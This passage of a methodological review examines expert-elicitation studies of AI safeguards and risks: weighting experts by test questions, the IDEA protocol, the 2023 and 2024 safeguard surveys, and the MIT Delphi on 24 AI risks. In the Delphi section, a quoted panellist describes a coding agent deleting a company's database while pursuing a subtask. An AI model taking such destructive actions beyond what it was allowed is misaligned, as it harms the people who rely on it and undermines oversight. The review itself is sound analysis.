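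The score in these comparisons is calibration multiplied by information, and weighting the experts raises it only by improving information. On the remaining questions, the weighted answers had a lower average calibration score than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54) but much narrower ranges. Calibration scores based on only two or three questions also can't reveal much overconfidence. An official who mainly fears underestimating the worst case might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

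Weighting seems to improve best guesses too, though by less than the headline figure implies. Cooke and colleagues report that the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.65 times the error from weighted distributions and 1.46 times the error from equally weighted ones. Equal weighting therefore produced about 13% more error than weighting by test answers, and even that difference was measured on the same questions that set the weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which any organiser could do without writing test questions. The improvement over a Delphi may also be smaller, because most Delphi organisers report the median of the best guesses, which a few extreme answers affect less than they affect the average.

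Cooke developed the method and helped write both of these evaluations. Researchers with no stake in it have had mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage on new questions across 28 of the early studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software. Eggstaff and colleagues found a significant advantage across 62 studies, using computer code that Colson and Cooke later corrected and reused.

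Cooke and colleagues ran a different test to see whether experts differ in skill at all. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, while luck would produce only two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least across the test questions.

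### Sea-level rise in 2100

The best-known recent application of the classical model is to future sea-level rise, where nobody can check the estimates for decades. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C. At two-day workshops, one in Washington and one near London, the specialists discussed the questions as a group, then privately gave percentiles for snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea, and for 16 test questions. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did.

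The analysts removed the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Eight of the remaining 20 had calibration scores above 0.01, and the published estimates combine their answers.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With other causes included, such as the expansion of warming seawater, the 95th percentile for 5°C exceeds two metres. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should allow for a rise of that size.

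Bamber and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented. The cut-off with the best score, 0.399, would have left only two experts. Lowering it widened the ranges moderately. Cooke and colleagues also recalculated the best-scoring weights for each of the 560 ways to leave out three of the 16 test questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that this kind of evidence supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

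The larger doubt is that the test questions needed answers the analysts could look up, so none could be about ice sheets in a world 5°C warmer, where the experts thought abrupt collapses might begin. A similar panel in 2012 had given a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm for warming of 3.5°C. The 2018 panel's range on a comparable basis was −1 to 170 cm for 5°C, and even its range for 2°C was slightly wider than the earlier panel's. Bamber and colleagues think the ranges probably widened because of research since 2012, including work on newly proposed ways ice cliffs could collapse. The earlier panel could hardly have allowed for those, however well its members did on test questions.

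### The IDEA protocol and the value of reputation

Test questions take time to write, so many organisers use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which usually counts experts equally. Panellists research the question and make a private estimate. They then see everyone's answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The organisers then average the results. Organisers don't seek consensus in the discussion, and they keep the scores anonymous in both rounds, as *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains. Some panels on AI and cyberattacks have also used IDEA.

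For each question, panellists give the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The order is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people consider both extremes before settling on a number. Since panellists choose different confidence levels, the organisers convert the ranges to a common level, often 80%. If an expert is 60% sure that a filter blocks between 40% and 60% of attacks, with a best guess of 50%, the organisers can use a normal curve to convert this to an 80% range of about 35% to 65%.

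The IDEA protocol recommends averaging the experts' lower, best and upper values separately, a practice Cooke and colleagues warn against. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence as mixed and offers averaging the distributions as an alternative.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested much the same procedure on 123 experts in medicine, ecology and biosecurity. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, the experts answered five to ten factual questions before discussion and again after it. Average accuracy improved in every workshop. The group's average after discussion was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, the initial answers of its most highly regarded member.

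The workshops don't show how much the discussion itself contributed. Some improvement in individual accuracy is automatic when answers converge, as the formula for the oncologists' forecasts implies, and no group reconsidered its answers without discussing them. But Burgman and colleagues knew the true answers, so they could tell that the experts had not converged on something worse. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, groups using it have also accurately predicted which scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments.

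Burgman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reputation could replace testing. Before answering the questions, the experts rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. In some workshops, they were mostly strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. Even so, people's ratings of themselves correlated strongly (0.85) with the ratings their colleagues gave them. More experienced people generally got higher ratings.

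The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between experts' ratings and their accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the six workshops, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so only a strong correlation would have been significant. Pooling the workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.18. Reputation may therefore carry a little information, but it would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

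Later work mostly agrees. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found no clear difference in performance by background among 76 participants, although published authors were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, education, publications and experience did not predict accuracy, but numeracy moderately predicted it. Specialists may even be too optimistic about their own field. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, forecasters gave at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts about studies in their own specialty and 51% of forecasts about other studies, but they were no more accurate in their own specialty.

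Delphi organisers usually choose panellists by their publications, job titles and recommendations from colleagues. These criteria may well exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but they are much less useful for deciding which of the remaining experts to believe.

### Test questions for AI safeguards

Many results in AI arrive within weeks, which is an advantage over glaciology. An organiser could ask panellists to predict the results of a safeguard test and score their predictions before the panel's final round.

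Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used questions like this to test panels of language models instead of people. The models were given various AI agents' success rates on a set of hacking tasks and estimated the rate for one more agent. Estimates from panels of two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The panellists' ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. A human panel could answer the same questions.

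These questions are about what AI systems can do, but a safeguards panel also needs questions about the effects of safeguards. Some invented examples show how closely a test question can resemble the question of interest.

| Question of interest | Possible test question |
|---|---|
| What share of attacks will a new filter block once attackers adapt? | What share did an older filter block in the third month of an unpublished test, after attackers had studied it? |
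| How much would compulsory outside testing reduce serious incidents? | Of 200 past incidents that a reviewer has just examined, how many involved a fault that a test before release would have revealed? |
| Would a licensing law reduce the risk of a catastrophe? | By how much did accidents fall after a licensing law in another industry, according to a study not yet published? |

The questions in the first pair are similar, since both are about filters under adaptive attack. In the second pair, the test question covers one step in the argument for outside testing but leaves out whether companies would fix the faults. In the third, the test question is about the effect of a law, but in an industry where the dangers and incentives may be quite different.

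Burgman and colleagues suggest taking test questions from unpublished data, earlier case studies and results from other places. AI companies hold much of the unpublished data on safeguards, so panellists who work for them may already know some of the answers. An organiser could take questions from several companies and ignore each panellist's answers about her own employer. Burgman and colleagues think whoever needs accurate answers should set the test. Here that would be the official, not the companies whose safeguards are under review.

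The main objection is that skill on test questions may not carry over to the question of interest. Colson and Cooke's method can't settle this, because the questions they held back were also test questions. In six of their 33 studies, experts estimated how much a programme of grants had increased children's enrolment in health insurance, a causal question like those about safeguards. Weighting experts by their scores worked better than weighting them equally in all six, but this was measured on test questions with known answers, not on the effect of the grants. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on something specific to the test questions, the advantage might not extend to other questions.

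Some evidence suggests that the test questions need to be close to the panel's actual subject. In an experiment Cooke published with Max Mendel and Wim Thijs in 1988, experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field. General knowledge would therefore be a poor test for a safeguards panel, and questions about hacking benchmarks may be a poor test for judging a licensing law. Weighting also can't change the panel's answer if good and bad performers give the same one, and forecasters' short-run accuracy has not correlated with their beliefs about long-run risks from AI.

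Test questions are most useful when they reproduce the conditions in which all the experts might be wrong. The ten experts in the earlier example thought a filter would block about 90% of attacks, but the true figure was 40%. A few questions about other filters under adaptive attack would probably have revealed that most of them gave ranges that were too high and too narrow. Even if every expert had failed, the organisers would have known not to publish the 90% estimate.

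## The 2024 survey of 76 experts on 27 AI safeguards

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which of 27 safeguards would reduce the largest risks from general-purpose AI models. Unlike a Delphi, the survey had only one round, so herding can't explain the respondents' agreement. But this also meant that experts on biological weapons and machine learning couldn't correct each other's mistaken ideas of how an attack would unfold. The survey also didn't include test questions to show whose judgment to trust.

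Uuk and colleagues started from the literature and narrowed 37 candidate safeguards to 27. Their study also included a workshop. They chose respondents for their expertise in AI safety or in one of four risk areas: disruption of critical sectors such as power and water; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and discrimination. Of the 76 respondents, 40.8% worked in academia and 39.5% at non-profit organisations. Only six (7.9%) worked in industry, although companies would have to carry out most of the safeguards. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

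For each risk area, respondents said how far they agreed that a safeguard would be effective. Three safeguards came out on top.

| Safeguard | Share agreeing that it is effective, from the lowest to the highest risk area |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |

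The order of these three means little. Even if all 76 had rated every safeguard and were a random sample of experts, a share of 86% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The gaps between risk areas are larger. Support for audits varied by 25 points depending on the risk they were meant to prevent, so an official worried about one risk should use the figure for that risk, not the average. If different specialists rated different areas, some of the variation may also come from who answered.

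Respondents also judged whether each safeguard was technically feasible, and at least 91% said yes for each of the 27. Ratings this close together can't help anyone choose between the safeguards. Uuk and colleagues learned more by asking experts for their preferred combination of safeguards. The same three appeared most often, each in more than 40% of the combinations. These choices are better evidence of priority than the agreement ratings, because an expert who approves of every safeguard still has to leave some out of the combination. A safeguard can have the approval of 80% of experts and be part of the preferred combination for only half of them.

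### The 2023 survey of AGI labs

An appendix to the 2024 study lists a longer pool of possible safeguards. The first 50 repeat the statements from an earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), in which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. They used the term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

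"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance", a 2023 paper, reports a survey in which 51 of the 92 people invited replied. Each statement said that AGI labs should do something, and respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven statements reached 98% agreement, including those on risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. The most disagreement, 16.2%, was with the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones.

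Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, which included definitions, questions about themselves and about 45 statements to rate. That allows at most about 15 seconds per statement, which is enough time to report an opinion but not to work out what an audit would catch.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and the statements support this. They asked experts whether labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage, establish "appropriate safety restrictions" and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People who would set very different limits can all strongly agree with such statements, because each can decide what counts as adequate, appropriate or sufficient. Support was lower for some statements that named a specific act, such as notifying other labs before a deployment (0.4 on average)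 or registering large training runs with a government (1.1). Vague wording doesn't fully explain the agreement, however, because the statement on third-party audits is fairly specific and scored 1.8.

Small differences in wording also mattered. The statements about security standards and enterprise risk management (a company-wide system for handling risk) had nearly the same form, and each named two published frameworks as examples. The security standards statement averaged 1.5, while the enterprise risk management statement averaged 1.0 and drew "I don't know" from a quarter of respondents. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents did not know what "enterprise risk management" meant.

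The researchers saw the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find practices with enough support for others to work out in detail. That is a reasonable use of the results. But the statements are about what labs *should* do, so the answers combine beliefs about effects with judgments about duties and costs. A respondent could support audits because the public has a right to outside scrutiny, while doubting that audits prevent many accidents. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons.

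Audits and risk assessments before deployment ranked near the top in both surveys, but this agreement is weak evidence of reproducibility. The later survey drew on the earlier one's list, Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both, and some people answered both.

### What "effective" meant

The 2024 survey asked about effects more directly. It asked respondents to assume that the law required each safeguard, that companies carried it out well and that competent authorities oversaw it. Without these assumptions, differences in how experts rated audits could reflect disagreement about politics rather than about audits. One expert might rate audits as ineffective because she expects companies to choose lenient auditors, while another might rate them as effective because he is imagining strict ones.

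However, the answers describe a safeguard under favourable conditions, which may be far from what a government would get. The same problem arose with carotid surgery where complication rates were high. Suppose audits would prevent 30% of serious incidents if everyone did them well, but there is only a one-in-four chance of that, and badly done audits prevent nothing. Then the expected reduction is 7.5%. An official needs both percentages, but the survey helps estimate only the first.

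Even for the first, it gives no number, because the question was not about the size of the effect. An invented example with ten experts shows how ranking safeguards by agreement can reverse their order by size of effect, which matters more.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk that the experts expect | 2%, according to all ten | 50%, according to seven; none, according to three |
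| Share who agree that it is effective | 100% | 70% |
| Average expected reduction | 2% | 35% |

Safeguard A ranks first in the survey because everyone agrees that it helps a little. Incident reporting might owe some of its lead to the same kind of agreement. A report usually can't undo the incident it describes, but it can help others avoid the next one, and it's hard to imagine reporting making things much worse. Incident reporting could also be very valuable, as it has been in aviation, and its 91% rating is compatible with either a small or a large benefit.

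The leading item also combined two safeguards, reporting incidents and sharing security information. Someone who believes in only one of them has no good way to answer. In 2023 they were separate statements, and reporting incidents scored slightly higher than sharing security information (1.7 against 1.5).

Agreement scales are also prone to what survey researchers call acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are given. This raises all the percentages but distorts the ranking less, as long as it affects every item equally. The order of the 27 safeguards may therefore be somewhat informative even if figures like "87% agree" exaggerate support.

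A ranking also can't include practices that the organisers left off the list. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, respondents proposed another 50 practices, all but two of which were suggested by only one person each. One was protection for whistleblowers, which drafters of European rules included the following year. When a list is drawn from published proposals, the safeguards that people already discuss get rated, and then get discussed more as a result. New ideas, and ideas from industries that AI researchers don't read about, can't be rated until the next survey.

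### Who answered

A survey on AI safeguards needs two kinds of knowledge. AI safety experts know what an audit or a filter does to a model, while specialists in fields such as biological weapons know which steps an attacker finds difficult and whether a model's help would matter. A high rating from both groups, each for its own reasons, would be more reassuring than agreement within either group.

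Uuk and colleagues compared the AI safety experts with the risk specialists but published only a chart, without the underlying numbers. The sample was also too small to reveal any but large differences. If each group had 38 members and about 75% of them approved of a safeguard, the groups would have to differ by almost 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Similar-looking results would therefore be weak evidence that the two groups agree.

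The 2023 survey gives figures by employer.

| Average agreement (−2 to 2) | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

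Lab staff were the most favourable overall. They were least keen on telling governments, which would give outsiders a say in when a model is released. Self-interest doesn't consistently explain their answers, because they were also the most willing to let competitors inspect their models, which would be uncomfortable for a company.

Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences on individual statements, but reported that the overall gaps between the labs and the other two groups were highly significant (*p* < 0.001). This overstates the evidence. The Mann–Whitney *U* test they used compares every member of one group with every member of the other. The labs had 25 respondents and academia had 13, which makes 325 pairs, so *U* could not exceed 325 if each person counted once. The published value is 325,295. They must have treated every rating as an independent observation, the same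 mistake that Carpenter and colleagues found in the older medical studies. Lab staff may well have been more favourable, but the survey compared only a few dozen people.

The experts also came from a small professional network. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their invitations probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggest that future surveys include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

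### How the surveys reached policy

Both groups of researchers wanted policymakers to use their results. Schuett and colleagues describe a path on which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators turn them into law. They hoped to help best practices emerge. The European Union soon offered an opportunity to inform policy, as its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and a Code of Practice was to explain how providers of general-purpose models could meet their obligations under it. The chairs of the drafting groups published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, and Uuk and colleagues' paper is dated the same month.

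The draft includes counterparts to all three top-rated safeguards. Companies would assess risks throughout a model's life, report serious incidents and allow independent experts to test the riskier models before deployment. But the Act already required companies to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, so the Code would have included these two measures even without the survey. The survey is more likely to have influenced the measure on independent testing. The Act requires companies to test their models against attacks, but the article that the draft quotes does not require outsiders to do it.

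There is little sign that the surveys were the reason. The chairs list their main inputs as nearly 430 submissions from interested parties, a workshop with AI companies, existing best practices, international agreements and, above all, the Act itself. They don't mention either survey there, but they also refer generally to the literature on AI governance, which might include both.

The surveys and the Code are more likely to be connected through people who took part in both. Rishi Bommasani, the last author of the 2024 paper, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright. Marta Ziosi, who answered that survey, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. Markus Anderljung, who helped write the 2023 survey and reviewed the 2024 one, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Ziosi and Anderljung still held these posts for the final version, the *Code of Practice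 for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They may have brought the results with them, or they may have held the same views throughout. Either way, an official who sees that both surveys and the Code recommend audits should not treat these as three independent endorsements.

The Code's drafters had open questions about who would count as a suitable outside evaluator given how immature the industry is, when testing before deployment might be counterproductive, and what a serious incident is. The 2024 survey could not have answered these questions, because its instructions were to assume good execution and competent oversight. The final Code settled some practical matters. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it sets deadlines for reporting incidents and requires companies to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards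 before putting the model on the market.

Later work has made clearer use of the surveys' lists of safeguards than of their percentages. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 proposed safeguards from 13 documents, including both surveys and the third draft of the EU Code. The two surveys supplied 79 of the entries. This is a sensible way to build a catalogue, but the number of documents that propose a safeguard does not measure support for it, because some of the documents copied from one another. Saeri and colleagues also found that writers use terms such as "red teaming" for different activities carried out by different people, which is another reason to be unsure what respondents had in mind when they agreed.

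A larger successor, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, has 2,206 entries from 47 documents. It comes with a warning that the entries are proposals, and that the database does not show which of them organisations use or how well they work. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the categories of Saeri and colleagues with what organisations did after real AI incidents. This shows which safeguards organisations use under pressure, but not whether they worked, which would require some comparison.

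### Third-party audits in practice

Audits before deployment are the easiest of the three leading safeguards to compare with recent experience, because two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that both found safety problems and that the developers dealt with them before release.

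This supports the experts' view up to a point. An audit prevents harm only if the auditors find a fault, the developer fixes it, and the fault would otherwise have caused an incident. The institutes' work shows that the first two steps can happen. It doesn't show how often the testers miss something, whether the company's own staff would soon have found the same faults, or how much harm the fixes prevented. Nobody can work out from these cases or the survey whether audits reduce serious incidents by 2% or 50%.

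The conditions also differ from those respondents were told to assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the weakest companies. Suppose audits halve incidents at companies that accept them, but those companies account for only a fifth of all incidents. Total incidents then fall by 10%. That result would not disprove an expert's judgment that compulsory audits are effective, but an official who relied on that judgment to introduce voluntary audits would get a smaller reduction than expected.

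Another argument for audits is that a company that loses money with every week of delay has a reason to decide that its own precautions are sufficient, while an outsider does not. Similar reasoning underlies financial audits, and it probably explains much of the support for audits in both surveys. But like the argument for compression stockings, it rests on a plausible mechanism. Data on how many faults auditors find, how many of those faults companies fix, and how many later incidents arise from faults the auditors missed would provide evidence that another round of opinions could not.

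### The case for asking experts anyway

Uuk and colleagues justify their survey by the lack of anything better. Earlier research had proposed many safeguards without establishing which ones experts thought would work, and governments were already writing rules. The researchers wanted their findings to inform those rules and called for more evidence on how the safeguards perform.

A year later, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which summarises the research for governments, said the effectiveness of current safeguards was still often uncertain and varied over time and between uses. Governments can't always wait for better evidence, and asking 76 people the same questions in private is better than relying on a single preferred adviser.

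The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is now robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. When a harm is already occurring, researchers can count cases before and after a company adopts a safeguard, although evidence of the harm alone doesn't establish which safeguard prevents it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they may have only expert opinion to rely on.

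The organisers could have learned more from the same 76 people by asking for the percentage by which a safeguard would reduce a stated risk, with a range, under both good and ordinary enforcement. They could also have asked what evidence each respondent was relying on, which would show whether many of them had relied on the same study. In 2023, respondents suggested that AGI labs should publicly predict how often harmful AI incidents will occur. If experts made such predictions too, organisers of later surveys could compare their opinions about safeguards with how accurate their predictions had been.

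## The MIT Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Between September and November 2025, a larger group of experts gave probabilities instead of degrees of agreement in a three-round study. Alexander Saeri, first author on the catalogue of 831 proposed safeguards, and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 panellists how much harm each of 24 risks from AI would do by September 2030, who was most exposed to it and who should deal with it. The researchers published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

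The study made the news mainly for its finding that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years (University of Queensland, 2026). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that 18 of the 24 risks had at least that probability. An official choosing safeguards might be more interested in the panel's two estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, which were 21.5% if current practices continue and about 12% if governments and companies take "pragmatic" steps. The study can't establish, however, that safeguards would produce this reduction.

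### Who was on the panel

The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also approached professional networks and posted a public form where people could nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk.

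Saeri and colleagues could track responses only from the 826 people invited through the database and the nominations, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists (40%) apparently came through the public form and the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

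Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, which kept them from guessing about unfamiliar fields. But some may have chosen their field because its dangers already alarmed them, and this could bias their ratings. Each risk also had its own panel, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so no probability in the study comes from all 272 experts.

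Of the 227 panellists who named their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors. One author, Marta Ziosi, answered the 2024 survey and helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, so the study is not entirely independent of those earlier endorsements.

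The panel held together well. In all, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds, whereas some Delphis lose half their members.

### What happened between rounds

Before revising their answers, panellists saw a histogram of everyone's ratings, a language model's summary of the written comments, and the anonymous comments themselves. They could therefore check the summary against the originals, whereas panellists in many Delphis see the arguments only in the organisers' summary.

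At least one panellist objected to a summary that mentioned experts who doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. The panellist argued that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while pursuing a subtask is acting on a goal that conflicts with a human one, whatever is going on inside it.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the ratings changed between rounds, but other researchers could calculate this from the data, which are online. Their supplement includes comments from people who changed their ratings and people who refused to. One panellist raised the vulnerability of education to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable", because other experts' comments made them think that students, teachers and administrators all now use AI tools. Another kept rating governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that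 a judge is not responsible for crimes. Someone who rated the property sector as far more vulnerable than the rest of the panel did also kept their rating, citing fraudsters who had sold houses they did not own.

These panellists gave reasons, which is some evidence against herding. But the researchers picked only three to five excerpts for most risks, looking for comments that were concrete, clear and distinct. The excerpts therefore can't show whether other panellists moved to the middle of the histogram without commenting.

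The later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers, so keeping a rating took no effort. In Meijering and Tobi's experiment, experts who saw their own previous answer changed it less often. Pre-filled answers probably reduced herding on this panel too, but they may also have discouraged people from reconsidering. A comparison group that revised its ratings without seeing the histograms would have helped separate these effects.

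### A 10% chance of what?

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A panellist who gave 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 points to levels 1 to 5 would be forecasting an average severity of 3.0 and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The scale covered ten kinds of harm. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

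These are the five risks with the highest average severity if current practices continue.

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
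| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the top of the list from the bottom. The list also changed when the researchers asked all the panellists to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality replaced competition and false information in the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Only 27% of the panel picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

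The count of 18 risks is also uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across that threshold. They chose 10% as a convenient reference level, and say that the probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

That belief varied enormously from one expert to another. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the interval in the table implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. This is more than the average itself. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority must have given very high figures. Ten invented answers with about the same average and spread show what this could look like:

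1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 22, 65 and 80%.

The mean is 21.5%, but the median is 10%. Most Delphi organisers report the median, but this study reported means for its probabilities. A reader who takes 21.5% as a typical panellist's view could be wrong by a factor of two. There is still a case for the mean, because a planner who can't tell which experts are right shouldn't ignore the two who are most worried.

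Some of the variation probably comes from people reading the question differently. One commenter in the supplement treats $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year and argues that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. On this reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain. Axios, by contrast, described a catastrophic outcome as a single event, which would be much less likely. Suppose one panellist in ten adds up the losses and answers 95%, while the other nine imagine a single event and answer 1%. The mean is 10.4%, which puts the risk above the reference level, although no panellist's estimate is close to 10%.

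Another panellist called the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed". If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI made society as a whole much better off. The scale also puts that loss on the same level as a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 per life. A 12% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean a 12% chance of mass death or of a decade of large insurance losses.

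The researchers anticipated some of these complaints. They had tested the scale on six experts and raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across different kinds of harm, and argue that a single scale covering 24 risks will inevitably be somewhat imprecise. This is reasonable, but even with the higher threshold, it is unclear whether losses add up over the five years. If they do, a risk that already causes $10 billion of damage a year would reach $50 billion by 2030, half the catastrophic threshold, without getting any worse.

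### Whether AI causes the harm

In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, and people may just associate it with every danger because it is becoming part of practically everything. His comment has no replies.

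A panellist had raised a similar problem during the study, asking whether harm meant an absolute amount or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The paper does not settle this, and it matters a great deal for safeguards. Suppose criminals would steal $80 billion online without AI and $110 billion with it. The $110 billion is over the catastrophic threshold, but even a perfect safeguard on AI systems would prevent only $30 billion of it.

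Saeri and colleagues defend the rough size of their estimates by saying that the estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. But 2% and 20% are also within an order of magnitude of each other, and they would justify very different policies. The forecasting question they cite also uses different thresholds, of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

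### From 18 risks to one headline

The University of Queensland's statement about "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophe correctly summarizes the panel's average beliefs. If one risk has a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the 24 does so can't be lower. How much higher it is depends on how closely the risks are linked. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but if the same disaster lay behind all of them, it might be little more than 21.5%. The researchers never asked about this, and they warn readers not to conclude that the panel thinks a catastrophe is likely.

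The scenario assumed that companies and governments would continue whatever they were already doing, although the University of Queensland described the 18 risks as what experts expect "if no action is taken". The 21.5% is therefore the risk that the panel thought would remain despite existing safeguards.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". It supports a similar claim with dam safety guidelines. The conclusion is hard to dispute if the panel's figures are about right, but the comparison with dams gives no reason to think they are. Dam engineers can check their estimates against a long record of dam failures, while the panellists had no such record of AI catastrophes.

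### What the fall from 21.5% to 12% measures

Panellists rated each risk again under a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations". The average chance of catastrophe fell for all the leading risks.

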